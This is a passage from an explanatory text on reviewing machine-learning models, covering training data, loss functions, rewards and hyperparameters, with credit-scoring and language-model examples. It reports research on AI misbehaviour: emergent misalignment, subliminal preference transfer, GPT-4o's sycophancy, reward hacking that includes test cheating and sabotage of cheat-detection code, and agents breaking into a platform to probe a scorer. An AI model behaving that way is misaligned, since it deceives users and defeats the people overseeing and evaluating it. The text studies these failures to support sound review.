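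Koh and Liang found that the estimates closely matched the results of actual retraining for logistic regression. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (Basu, Pope and Feizi, 2021) found them fairly accurate for shallow networks but often wrong for deeper ones. The formula assumes that training has settled at a minimum of the loss and that the retrained model will end up nearby, and deep networks can violate both assumptions. Developers are unlikely to retrain a frontier model without one document just to check an estimate. A bank whose model was trained on 50,000 loans can instead delete the loans in question and retrain.

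### Insecure code and broad misconduct

Reviewing what the training data contains is useful to the extent that someone who knows the data can predict roughly what the model will do. In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported a case in which such prediction failed. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, meaning that they trained the finished model further on a smaller data set. The set contained 6,000 requests for code, each paired with an answer that had a security flaw. Afterwards the model praised dictators and recommended crimes in reply to questions unrelated to code. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) puts the rate of such answers at 20% on eight selected questions and 6% on a set of 48 that the researchers had fixed in advance.

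Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment. Fine-tuning in general is unlikely to be the cause, because models fine-tuned on secure code did not show the effect. Models fine-tuned on nearly the same insecure code also did not show it when the request said the code was for teaching computer security. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model from Alibaba.

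A reviewer who read those 6,000 answers would have found the flaws and expected a model that writes bad code. Other data would be harder to catch. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong advice in eight areas, including health, law and car maintenance. Every set produced broad misconduct. When asked how to make money quickly, a model trained on bad car advice proposed robbing a bank. Subtle errors had a slightly larger effect than obvious ones. When the researchers mixed good and bad examples, misconduct appeared when 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. Research on data poisoning suggests that much smaller amounts of malicious data can change a model's behaviour.

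Wang and colleagues attribute the spread to characters that the model learned to imitate in pre-training. A malicious or sarcastic character is more likely to give bad advice, so training on bad advice strengthens that character, which then shapes answers on every subject. This fits the classroom control, since a teacher who supplies flawed code on request need not be malicious. The explanation also implies that the effect depends on what the model had learned before it was trained on the new data.

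Later work supports the idea that the effect of training data depends on the model. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used a model's internal activity before fine-tuning to predict how well it would behave afterwards. Nadaf trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on the insecure and classroom code from the original study and did not reproduce the contrast. The insecure code led to misconduct in 1.8% to 5.2% of answers, and the classroom version in 4.5% to 8.0%. A reviewer who had concluded from the GPT-4o results that the classroom version was safe would have been wrong about the smaller Qwen model.

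In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) looked for the origin of the malicious characters. In four open models, they found patterns of internal activity that produced misconduct when strengthened. They then ranked a million web documents by how strongly each one triggered those patterns. The highest-ranked documents were about villains, domination and harmful power. Fine-tuning on those documents did not reliably make models misbehave, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model had written from the same material did. The test had limits, because the models' real pre-training data is secret, so the documents were stand-ins, and a short round of fine-tuning differs from pre-training. Even so, it did not support a plausible link between the documents and the misconduct.

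### A preference passed on through numbers

A reviewer could see that something was wrong with the insecure code, but in 2025 Cloud and colleagues described a case where the training data showed no visible problem. They instructed one language model, the teacher, to love a particular animal, then had it continue lists of random numbers and discarded any reply that contained anything else. When they fine-tuned another copy of the same model, the student, on the remaining lists, it named the teacher's animal as its favourite more often than before, an effect they called subliminal learning.

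Training on another model's output can strongly shift a model's preferences, even when that output is only number sequences. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) trained student models based on a Qwen model on 100,000 number sequences from a teacher model with a preference for cats. When asked which animal they loved, the students named a cat 42% of the time, compared with 8% for the original model. When one of these students was used to process an image generator's text prompts, the generator also drew cats more often.

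Cloud and colleagues proved a result that helps to explain why the lists need not mention animals. Suppose that teacher and student start with the same parameters and that the teacher acquired its trait through a small change in them, Δ. On any input, the teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ, where the matrix J records how much each output responds to each parameter. A small training step that reduces the squared difference moves the student's parameters in the direction JᵀJΔ. The overlap between this step and the teacher's change is

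Δᵀ(JᵀJΔ) = |JΔ|²

which is never negative. Imitating the teacher on any subject therefore moves the student towards it or at right angles to it, but not away. As Madl (2026), in *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*, points out, this leaves open how much of the trait gets through.

Researchers disagree about how the trait passes from teacher to student in practice, and Amjith and colleagues review three explanations. The trait may be carried by the few positions where teachers with different preferences would have written different numbers. Particular numbers may be tied to particular words, so that making "087" more likely also makes "owl" more likely. Or the student may learn a constant shift in its internal activity that has a similar effect to the teacher's instruction.

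Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, doubt that the effect is robust. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that uses less computation because it trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. The effect was strongest when the added set was of moderate size, and it disappeared when the researchers trained all the model's parameters. It also depended on the system prompt, the instruction that precedes a conversation. In one setting, the student model named wolves 8.9% of the time before training. After training, it did so 50.4% of the time when tested with the system prompt used in training, and 12.9% when tested without one. Amjith and colleagues also used LoRA, so their results do not show whether the effect occurs without it. Cloud and colleagues found the effect in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, but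 OpenAI does not say how that service trains models.

Even when a trait passes from teacher to student, it may change. Students of a teacher that hated cats still named a cat as an animal they loved 39% of the time, so they picked up the topic but mostly not the dislike. For the colour crimson, however, the teacher's feelings made a large difference. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that a student could pick up a related trait more strongly than the one its teacher had. A reviewer who knew the teacher's preference exactly could therefore still be wrong about the student's.

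Filtering the training data does not reliably stop a student model from picking up its teacher's preferences. Madl excluded the names of certain companies and similar entities from what the student learned to predict, yet the student's average probability of producing the excluded name rose about 2,500-fold, to 0.40, because related words carried the preference. Cloud and colleagues had found that a student with a different base model from its teacher did not acquire the trait, which suggests keeping teacher and student unrelated. But in Madl's experiments, the transfer of single words did not depend on a shared starting point. It is most useful for a reviewer to know which models generated the text, so the EU form's line for naming them is more useful here than any sample of the text.

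### Gaps that only the data reveals

Defenders of data review can reply that these experiments test the effects of data that is present, while a reviewer's most valuable findings are often about data that is missing. The bank's outcomes analysis will never include the applicants it rejected. An explanation of the trained model may show that a past bankruptcy raises the estimate slightly, but not that loan officers had already removed the riskiest applicants with past bankruptcies from the data. Even a complete account of the model's calculations would not show that it had learned about five-year loans only from those that ended early.

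Other kinds of review could also find such gaps. For example, someone who suspects that a model handles self-employed applicants badly can write a test for them. But they first need a reason to suspect a problem, and counting the applicants of each kind in the training data is an easy way to find one.

Finding a gap in the training data gives reviewers a firmer basis for a decision than finding none. If a bank's training data includes only three self-employed borrowers, the bank has good reason not to use the model for self-employed applicants until it has more data. Even with 5,000, the model may treat them badly, because training is underspecified, meaning that models that behave differently can fit the same data equally well.

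Reviewers have limited time to read training data, and for language models, Wang and colleagues recommend that developers give priority to verifying data used near the end of training. They found that a few hundred good examples at that stage could undo the misconduct that 6,000 bad ones had caused. People can read fine-tuning sets of that size in full, as they can the loan table, though catching subtle errors would take readers who know the subject.

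## Reviewing the loss function and the reward

The objective is the closest thing a learned model has to a written theory, because it defines what counts as an error and training adjusts every parameter to reduce that error. A person chose it, and it usually fits on one line. A reviewer can therefore read it in a minute, whereas no one can read ten trillion tokens of training data.

The scorecard's equation included claims about borrowers, but log loss is an objective, which only specifies what the developers decided to count as success. A reviewer therefore has to ask whether a model that scored perfectly by this measure would be the model the bank needs, and whether training is likely to produce it.

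### What a loss function commits its developers to

Log loss is the two-outcome case of cross-entropy, which works for any number of outcomes:

loss = −Σ yₖ ln pₖ

Here pₖ is the probability the model gives to outcome k, and yₖ is 1 for the outcome that occurred and 0 for the rest, so the loss depends only on the probability of the actual outcome. For a language model in pre-training, the outcomes are all the tokens that could come next. The loss is 0.69 if the model gave the actual next token a probability of 50%, and 4.61 if it gave 1%.

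Cross-entropy suits a bank that needs accurate probabilities. If 20% of a group of borrowers default, an estimate of 20% for each gives an average loss of 0.500, while 10% gives 0.545 and 30% gives 0.526, so minimizing the loss favours the true rate. But every loan counts equally, so a missed default on $1,000 adds as much to the loss as one on $50,000. In language-model pre-training, a false statement that many web pages repeat can have a lower loss than a true one that few contain. A reviewer can raise both objections without seeing any results.

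The bank must also turn the probability into a decision. Suppose that accepting a borrower who defaults costs $5,000, ten times the $500 it loses by refusing one who would have repaid. The expected cost of accepting is 5,000p and the expected cost of refusing is 500(1 − p), so the bank should refuse when

5,000p > 500(1 − p), or p > 1/11, about 9%

The bank refuses the scorecard's applicant, whose estimated chance of default is 21%. If a default cost only three times as much as a wrong refusal, the cut-off would be 25% and the applicant would get the loan. Someone at the bank should have to defend the ratio of ten and explain why it leaves out what a wrong refusal costs the borrower.

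Developers sometimes put the ratio into training instead, by multiplying the loss on every default by ten. The outputs are then no longer probabilities of default. Training pushes the output for a borrower with a true 1/11 chance of default towards 50%, so the right cut-off becomes 50%. If the bank kept the 9% cut-off, it would count the cost of default twice and refuse everyone whose real chance of default was above about 1%. A measure of how well the model ranks borrowers would look normal, but a reviewer could find the mistake by arithmetic from the loss and the decision rule.

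A cut-off also relies on the probabilities staying correct. In *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction*, Shoeibi, Shabanpour and colleagues (2026) trained models on LendingClub loans from 2013 and tested them on loans from 2016. The models ranked borrowers about as well as before, but their estimates were too low because the share of loans with a default label had risen from 15.6% to 23.3%. If everyone's odds of default rose by the same factor, an applicant given a 9% chance of default by the model had a chance of about 14%. Shifting all the estimates by one constant removed most of the mismatch, although the data could not show what had caused it.

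Aldridge and Krawciw (2026) argue in *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* that firms should review a reward function as rigorously as any other risk policy. In their example of fraud detection, developers set one penalty for missing a fraud and another for blocking an honest customer. If nobody reviews the second penalty, the model can learn to block members of one ethnic group by using inputs that correlate with ethnicity.

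### Fitting a reward model to preferences

Nobody has a formula for a helpful answer. Developers instead show people, or another AI model, two answers to the same prompt and ask which is better. They then fit a reward model, usually a language model altered to output a single number, so that its scores account for the choices. The standard link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model:

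P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers. Equal scores imply a 50% chance that a judge prefers A, a lead of 1 for A implies about 73%, and a lead of 2 implies about 88%. Training minimises log loss on the judges' choices. When A leads by 1, the loss is 0.31 if the judge chose A and 1.31 if the judge chose B.

A reviewer can challenge this formula's assumptions that every answer belongs on a single scale and that disagreement between judges is noise. Suppose 60% of judges always prefer a detailed answer and 40% always prefer a short one. The best fit scores the detailed answer 0.41 higher, and later training pushes the model towards detailed answers for everyone, including users who prefer short ones.

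In reinforcement learning, developers use the reward model to train the language model itself. They maximise

average reward − β × KL(trained model, starting model)

The second term penalizes the trained model for drifting from the starting model. KL divergence measures how far the probabilities of its answers have moved, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Developers include the penalty because a reward model can give high scores to strange answers unlike any that the judges compared. In the objective's exact solution, each answer's original probability is multiplied by e^(r/β), and the results are rescaled to add up to one. With β = 0.5, if one answer's reward is 1 higher than another's, its odds relative to the other are multiplied by about 7.4.

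Solving the equation is not enough to predict what training will produce, however. *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) with β = 0.005. After 200 steps, changes to the reward had moved the model's habits less than a quarter as far as the solution implied. In longer runs, the movement levelled off short of the solution.

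A more serious difficulty for the reviewer is that the reward in "maximise the average reward" is now the output of a second neural network. Someone can defend a number such as a bank's cost ratio, but a reward model may have billions of parameters and no written logic of its own.

### A label that stands in for something else

An objective can be clearly stated and still be the wrong one. Health systems in the United States use commercial software to select patients with complex needs for extra care. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied one widely used product and found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same risk score. Correcting the disparity would have raised the share of Black patients among those receiving extra care from 17.7% to 46.5%.

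The cause was the label the software predicted, which was the cost of a patient's care rather than how ill the patient was. The health system spent less on Black patients because they had less access to care. Two patients with the same severe diabetes might cost $12,000 and $5,000 a year because the first sees specialists and the second cannot get appointments. A model that predicted both costs exactly would rank the second patient far lower, so better accuracy would not have helped. Obermeyer and colleagues note that cost even looked like an effective proxy for health by some measures of predictive accuracy.

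Reading the objective reveals the gap between cost and need, but it is less clear how easily a reviewer would have seen that the gap mattered. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that a conventional validity check would have cleared the label, because cost is well measured and reliably tracks the use of care. A checklist could therefore miss the problem. But a reviewer who wrote down the decision (who needs extra care?) next to the label (who will cost the most?) could ask who might be very ill and cheap to treat. People who struggle to reach a doctor are an obvious answer. Confirming the suspicion takes a second measure of health, and the researchers used signs of uncontrolled illness.

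A faulty label also changes which inputs are useful. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* discusses this problem using the same case. Good insurance, for example, helps predict high spending but is hardly a sign of illness. Adding it to the model could improve cost predictions while making the choice of patients worse.

The size of the effect may not carry over to other hospitals. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* points out that Obermeyer and colleagues studied one algorithm at one academic medical centre. The argument about the label depends less on the sample, because it applies wherever equally ill people receive unequal amounts of care.

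### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a reward that combines many signals with different weights, including whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened the primary signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

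Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI gave no weights, but an example with invented ones shows how changes that are harmless separately can be harmful together. Suppose the primary signal scores a frank answer 1.0 and a flattering one 0.4, while user feedback scores them 0.3 and 0.8. If feedback has 10% of the weight, the frank answer scores higher overall, 0.93 to 0.44. A change that raises feedback's weight by 20 percentage points, to 30%, keeps the frank answer ahead, 0.79 to 0.52. Three such changes together raise it to 70%, and the flattering answer then leads, 0.68 to 0.51.

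A thumbs-up records whether a user liked an answer at that moment, and people tend to like agreement. A reviewer who knew this could have predicted that the model would become more sycophantic. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, and the company's written specification for its models discouraged it. The company's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), attributed the error to focusing "too much on short-term feedback".

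Nobody could tell from the list of signals how sycophantic the model would become, and OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy. The update did well on the standard tests. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because the small group of users who tried it liked it. This user trial was a weak check because it measured much the same judgement that the new signal had already rewarded.

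This account comes from OpenAI, which called it an early assessment. The company also said that ChatGPT's memory of past conversations may have made the effect worse in some cases.

### Rewards open to exploitation

Even with sensible weights, a model may raise its reward in ways the developers never intended, which is called reward hacking. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of a rise in reward it can account for. The researchers trained language models of one to two billion parameters against reward models of similar size, and separately scored the answers with two larger reward models as a stand-in for true quality. Between 41% and 66% of the gain in reward had no matching gain in quality. Quality mostly levelled off rather than collapsing, which the researchers attribute to the drift penalty. The larger reward models can also be wrong, although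 two unrelated language models agreed with them on about 86% of comparisons.

Two of the reward models picked the better answer equally often, in 79.8% of held-out pairs. Their developers had trained them with the same kind of loss on preference pairs from the same pool. One, built on a Qwen model, gave higher scores to answers with confident details. The other, built on Meta's Llama, gave higher scores to answers that appeared diligent, such as those explaining how to look something up. The researchers then used each reward model to train language models and asked them about 300 studies, laws, towns and other things that do not exist. Models trained with the Qwen reward model invented details in 97% to 100% of cases. Those trained with the Llama reward model did so in 17% to 30%, but they also left many ordinary factual questions unanswered, 67% in one case and 98% in the other. A reviewer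 could not have found either fault by reading the objectives, because both used the same formula.

The two scorers also overrated answers that repeated a user's mistake. Yet the language models did not become more sycophantic in training, because neither scorer scored such answers higher than correct ones. Training makes a fault worse when the scorer rewards it, but not when the scorer merely fails to detect it. This fits OpenAI's explanation, in which the thumbs-up signal favoured agreement.

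Reviewers can find out what a reward model favours by experiment. One method is to delete a feature, such as all the headings, from an answer and see how far the score falls. Wang, Zhang and colleagues found a better method for predicting the effect of replacing one reward model with another. They sampled 16 answers to each prompt, scored them with both reward models and checked which features went along with a rise in score:

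change in a feature ≈ κ × average covariance(feature, new score − old score)

The covariance is positive when answers with more of the feature tend to gain more, and κ reflects how long and how fast training runs. For example, if the new scorer raises the score of the longest of several answers to a prompt and lowers that of the shortest, the forecast is longer answers. Before training, the researchers forecast how deliberate changes to the reward would affect headings, lists, summaries and length. They got the direction right in all 20 cases where the forecast was the same for every starting model. The method accounted for 82% of the change in headings, list markers and length. The method based on deletion accounted for 50% and missed most of the growth in length.

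Those figures leave out two further changes to the reward, after which many answers ran to the maximum length, an outcome a reviewer would especially want to foresee. The method also predicted quality poorly over a longer period. It ranked the deliberate changes almost perfectly by how much unearned reward they produced in the first 30 steps, but by step 200 the ranking had largely reversed. The ranking held when the researchers switched to reward models trained on more data or built on another base model, as a developer might. All this work used one small language model, and nobody has shown that the forecasts hold for a frontier model.

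Scoring with a program, such as one that runs tests on the model's code, makes the reward readable again but does not stop a model from exploiting it. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) studies simple grid-based games with a visible reward and a hidden measure of safety. It reports that training directly on the visible reward reliably raised that reward but did not improve the safety measure and sometimes lowered it. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) argues that reward hacking becomes a systemic problem rather than a set of local bugs once models can reason about how developers evaluate them.

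In November 2025 Anthropic reported that reward hacking can also change how a model behaves outside the tasks where it learned to cheat. Its researchers gave a pre-trained model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, such as ending the program with a signal of success before any test could fail. They then trained the model on real coding tasks that they knew to be vulnerable to cheating. After learning to cheat, the model also cooperated with malicious users and sabotaged code for detecting cheats, although the training had rewarded neither. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it kept cheating, but most of the wider misconduct disappeared. Context had mattered in a similar way in narrow fine-tuning, where a classroom setting changed the effect of training on insecure code.

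A careful programmer could have found the hole in those tests by reading them, but could not have found the wider misconduct that way, because the scoring program was the same whether or not the instructions permitted cheating. Scorers can also matter outside training. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found in August 2026 that when OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, their main motive seemed to be to understand an evaluation's scorer.

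### A correct reward and a different goal

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes a failure that occurred even though the reward was not faulty. The researchers trained neural networks to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The reward was 10 for reaching the coin and 0 for everything else. In every training level, the coin was at the far right. When the researchers put it somewhere else, the trained character still dodged the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand end.

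Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, where a model keeps its skills in a new setting but acts as if it were pursuing another goal. This is a case of underspecification because the training reward was the same for running right and fetching the coin, and so could not favour one over the other.

The CoinRun fault also differs from reward hacking in its effect on the score. The CoinRun character scored poorly once the coin had moved, but a model that exploits its reward scores highly on it. If someone can still measure the reward after release, continuing to do so would therefore expose the CoinRun fault but not a hacked reward. A bank, for example, can eventually measure it by waiting to see which borrowers default.

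A reviewer who looked at the levels as well as the reward would have noticed where the coin always was. It was harder to tell whether the network had learned from this to run right or to run to the wall beside the coin. The researchers made the wall passable, and all 114 times the character reached it, it went straight through and kept going, which showed that the network had learned to run right. Yet the critic, a second network that estimates future reward and guides training, gave its highest values to positions just before the wall, so two networks trained together on the same reward had learned different substitutes for it.

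Varying the training levels reduces the problem. Placing the coin at random in 2% of them greatly improved the results. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of the level was enough for the character to find them anywhere. *CoinRun* (2023) claims to fix the problem without changing the original levels, by letting the model keep learning on the new ones without seeing any reward there. Each remedy depends on someone suspecting that the coin might move. When several features coincide with the reward, a developer has to think of each one to vary it.

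### What a reader could have foreseen

These cases are easy to judge in hindsight. Every label is a proxy, including the default label in the loan table, and many such labels do no great harm. The same is true of rewards. According to Aldridge and Krawciw, Skalse and colleagues proved in 2022 that, without restrictive assumptions, most proxy rewards can in principle be hacked. A reviewer who objects only that a label is a proxy, or that a model could exploit a reward, would object to sound models as often as to unsound ones.

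An objection to a loss function or reward is useful if it identifies cases where the measure diverges from its purpose and a way to check them. A reviewer who knew something about who gets medical care could have raised such an objection to the health-cost label before anyone trained the model. A reviewer could also have caught the cost ratio that the bank applies twice, without any outside knowledge. For GPT-4o, a reviewer could have identified the risk of sycophancy and asked for a test of it. That would have been enough to justify delaying the release, even though the reviewer could not have predicted how strong the effect would be.

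Reviewers would have had to test the two equally accurate scorers on sample answers to find the invented details and unanswered questions they produced, because reading would not have revealed these problems. Changing the CoinRun reward would not have helped, because it was already correct. The network could have learned from the levels either to fetch the coin or to run right, and it learned to run right because its architecture and training method made that easier to learn.

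## Justifying the algorithm, architecture and hyperparameters

The CoinRun network learned to run to the right because of its inductive bias, the tendency of an architecture and training method to produce some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well.

Every learning method has an inductive bias, because no data set covers every case. Suppose a bank has records only for borrowers earning $30,000, 12% of whom defaulted, and borrowers earning $50,000, 8% of whom defaulted. A straight line through the two points gives a default rate of 10% at $40,000 and an impossible minus 2% at $100,000. A decision tree with one question gives 12% to everyone below some income cut-off and 8% to everyone above it, including anyone earning $100,000. Both models fit the records exactly, and they disagree about other borrowers only because the developers chose different forms.

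Part of the bias comes from the model's form, and reviewers can read it much as they read the scorecard's theory. The rest comes from how training searches among possible solutions, which researchers only partly understand.

### Assumptions a reviewer can read

The scorecard adds up straight lines. A looser model keeps the sum but gives each input a curve of its own:

log-odds of default = b + f₁(debt) + f₂(credit use) + f₃(income) + …

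This form is called additive. As in the scorecard, the effect of debt on the log-odds does not depend on income.

The depth limit in boosted trees builds in a similar assumption. A tree with one split uses one input, so a sum of such trees is additive. With at most d splits in a row, at most d inputs can interact, so a depth of two assumes that no three inputs have a joint effect beyond that of their pairs. A limit on the number of leaves rules out much less. AlMarri and colleagues allowed 63 leaves per tree, which takes 62 splits, enough for a single path to involve all 21 of their inputs.

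A monotonic constraint allows the estimate to move in only one direction as an input rises. Suppose 40 of 200 borrowers with two missed payments defaulted (20%), and 6 of 40 borrowers with three missed payments defaulted (15%). An unconstrained model may learn that a third missed payment makes a borrower safer, although a gap of this size could easily be chance. With the constraint, the training software rejects any split that would give the side with more missed payments a lower value, and it limits later splits so that they cannot reverse the order. Each tree's output therefore never falls as missed payments increase, and neither does the sum of the trees. The best constrained fit gives both groups the same rate, 46 out of 240, or about 19%.

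The constraint could be wrong. If the bank cuts the instalments of anyone who misses a third payment, those borrowers may default less often. The constraint also holds only while the other inputs stay fixed. If another column records whether the borrower is on a repayment plan, a third missed payment changes both columns, and the estimated risk can still fall.

Image networks often assume translation symmetry, meaning that they treat a pattern the same way wherever it appears. A convolutional layer enforces this by applying the same small grid of weights, perhaps three by three, at every position in the image. That grid has nine weights, whereas connecting each pixel of a 200 by 200 image to an output at each position would take 1.6 billion. The assumption suits runway detection, because a runway can appear anywhere in the camera's view. It is less suitable for scanned loan forms, where the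 same figure means income in one box and debt in another.

### Reasons from the problem and reasons from results

Some reasons for a design choice come from the problem, such as "default risk should not fall as arrears rise". This is a claim about borrowers, including those the bank has never lent to, and an experienced lender can dispute it without seeing the model. Other reasons come from results, such as "it scored best", which covers only the loans used for scoring.

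Developers can easily present a choice based on trial results as if it were based on the nature of the problem. A team might try regression, trees and a neural network, keep the trees because they performed best, and then write that trees capture complex relationships. That statement would be equally true if trees were a bad choice. A reviewer can ask which relationship is complex and why, whether anyone wrote the reason down before the first trial, and what result would have changed the team's mind.

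Developers cannot justify every choice from the problem itself. For example, nothing known about borrowers implies a learning rate of 0.05 instead of 0.03. The European Central Bank (ECB), which decides whether the banks it supervises may use their own models to calculate capital requirements, accepts this. In its guide to internal models, the ECB (2026) expects banks to set hyperparameters by how well the model generalises to new data, unless they can justify another basis. The reviewer then has to check whether the developers measured generalisation fairly.

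Developers can justify other hyperparameters with both kinds of reason. A minimum of 200 loans per leaf may have scored well, but developers can also defend it by arithmetic. If the true default rate is 20%, the measured rate has a standard error of about 9 percentage points with 20 loans and about 3 with 200.

### What the ECB, PRA and OSFI ask

The ECB's guide is the most detailed of three supervisory texts on this point. Its July 2025 revision clarified the use of machine learning, and the June 2026 version removed unrelated material. The guide explains how the ECB interprets existing EU law and adds no new rules. Its definition of machine learning excludes logistic regression, so its machine learning section would not cover the scorecard.

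For models that do count, validators should assess whether the complexity is justified and how stable the results are under another method, other hyperparameters or another random seed. Banks should weigh complexity against gains in performance and benefits such as more efficient decisions, and avoid any that is unnecessary. They should ensure that the model and its inputs have an economic rationale, and provide more justification when there are many inputs. Documentation should let someone else replicate the model, so banks should store the random seeds and, for some methods, the exact order of the training records.

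The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) sets out general principles in *SS1/23* (2023), which took effect in May 2024 and is relevant to banks with permission to use internal models for capital. It covers every model that informs their business decisions, including vendor models, whatever the technology. Its five principles include development and independent validation, and a sub-principle deals with risks from AI. Such a bank therefore justifies a tree ensemble under the same principles as a regression. In April 2026 the PRA (2026) added that these expectations are not conditions for approving an internal model.

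*Guideline E-23* (2025), from Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), defines model development as selecting "conceptually sound methodologies, data, and algorithms" and asks institutions to have guidelines for doing so. Independent reviewers should then assess conceptual soundness and examine novel algorithms. The guideline covers all federally regulated financial institutions, including insurers, and takes effect on 1 May 2027. It mentions "parameter optimization" but, unlike the ECB, does not explain how to separate tuning data from test data.

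Neither the ECB nor OSFI specifies how large an improvement must be to justify a given amount of complexity. A validator therefore has to measure the improvement and argue whether it is large enough.

### Testing whether complexity earns its place

The usual method is to compare the model with a challenger. A series of challengers, each with one more kind of freedom than the last, is more informative than a single one because it shows which freedom helps. The results below are invented for illustration. AUC, the measure quoted for the face classifier, is here the chance that a model ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random borrower who repaid. Guessing scores 0.5.

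| Model | What it allows | AUC on later loans |
|---|---|---|
| Scorecard | Straight lines | 0.740 |
| Trees with one question | Curves | 0.757 |
| Trees with two questions in a row | Curves and interacting pairs | 0.762 |
| Trees with eight questions in a row | Interactions among up to eight inputs | 0.763 |

The deep trees beat the scorecard by 0.023. Curves for individual variables account for 0.017 of that gain, and interactions between pairs of variables account for another 0.005. Unless the remaining 0.001 persists across random seeds and later periods, a validator should ask why the bank wants trees more than two splits deep.

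Even a larger improvement in AUC may not change any lending decisions. AUC counts every pair of borrowers equally, so the complex model's advantage could come from ranking applicants the bank would refuse anyway. The validator should compare the models near the cut-off and in monetary terms, using the costs of defaults and wrong refusals that the bank has already had to defend.

For a fair comparison, the validator should give the simpler model the same data and a comparable amount of tuning, since developers have little reason to tune a model they hope to beat. Retired models can also be used for comparison, since OSFI expects institutions to keep them for a time as a benchmark or fallback.

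A new model (the challenger) may lose to the existing one only because it has too little data. In *The Challenger* (2025), Digalakis, Pérignon and colleagues study a lender that gains a new kind of information about borrowers. The old model has a long history to learn from, while the challenger has only the few loans that include the new information. In their credit-scoring test, rules based only on the challenger's current score could reject a good model because of a noisy early result. A rule that also used its projected rate of improvement was more stable.

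Under their assumptions, the best time to train and evaluate the challenger grows in proportion to T^(1/(1+α)), where T is the period available for collecting data and α is the speed at which the challenger learns. With α = 0.5, a period eight times as long justifies waiting four times as long. The rule also includes costs, so a bank may reasonably drop a slow-learning challenger that would eventually have outperformed the old model. Because that decision would be based on money, the validator shouldn't cite it as evidence that the old model's design is sounder.

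### Two hundred trials and one winner

Developers usually choose hyperparameters by training many configurations and keeping the one with the best validation score. This amounts to testing many times and reporting the best result.

Suppose 200 configurations of a tree model all have a true AUC of 0.750, and each measured AUC contains independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.005. That is roughly the sampling error when AUC is measured on 18,000 loans of which a fifth defaulted. The largest of 200 draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.75 standard deviations above the mean, so the best-scoring configuration would measure about 0.764, which is 0.014 above its true AUC. If a validator compares that score with an untuned scorecard whose true AUC is also 0.750, the tree model's added complexity will seem justified even though it does not improve the true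 AUC.

The inflation grows slowly with the number of trials. Ten configurations produce about 0.008 and 10,000 about 0.019. In *Spurious Predictability in Financial Machine Learning* (2026), Nikolopoulos studies the same effect in trading strategies and adjusts for trials that resemble one another. With K trials, he estimates the effective number as

K_eff = K² / (sum of the squared correlations between all trials)

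where the sum includes each trial's correlation of 1 with itself. If the 200 configurations form 20 unrelated families of ten, and scores within a family have a correlation of 0.9, K_eff is about 24 and the inflation falls to about 0.01. Configurations scored on the same loans usually do share noise, because an easy sample raises all their scores together. The figure of 0.014 is therefore high for many real searches.

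Search is still worth doing when configurations really differ. If their true AUCs also vary with a standard deviation of 0.005, the winner of 200 will score about 0.019 above the average, and about half of that lead will be real. Nikolopoulos calls the remaining exaggeration a winner's curse. The bank can keep the winner, but it needs to measure the winner's performance again.

The simplest remedy is a final test on loans that played no part in training or tuning. In the example, the winner's score on these loans averages 0.750, the correct value. The ECB asks for out-of-sample data to be independent of both the data used to fit the parameters and the data used to set the hyperparameters. The test works only once, because if the team dislikes the result, changes the model and tries again, the final test becomes part of the search. Picking the best of ten such attempts would inflate the score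 by about 0.008.

Nested validation suits a bank with too few loans to set many aside. The developers divide the data into, say, five parts. They run the entire search on four parts and score the winning configuration on the fifth. They repeat this until each part has been held out once, then average the five scores. If each search uses five-fold validation, 200 configurations require 5,000 training runs, plus five to refit the winners. The average measures the performance of the search procedure, not of any one model. The five searches may also pick very different settings, in which case the validator learns that the data give little reason to prefer any of them. Random division can put later loans in training and earlier ones in the test, so where conditions change over time the developers should divide the data by date.

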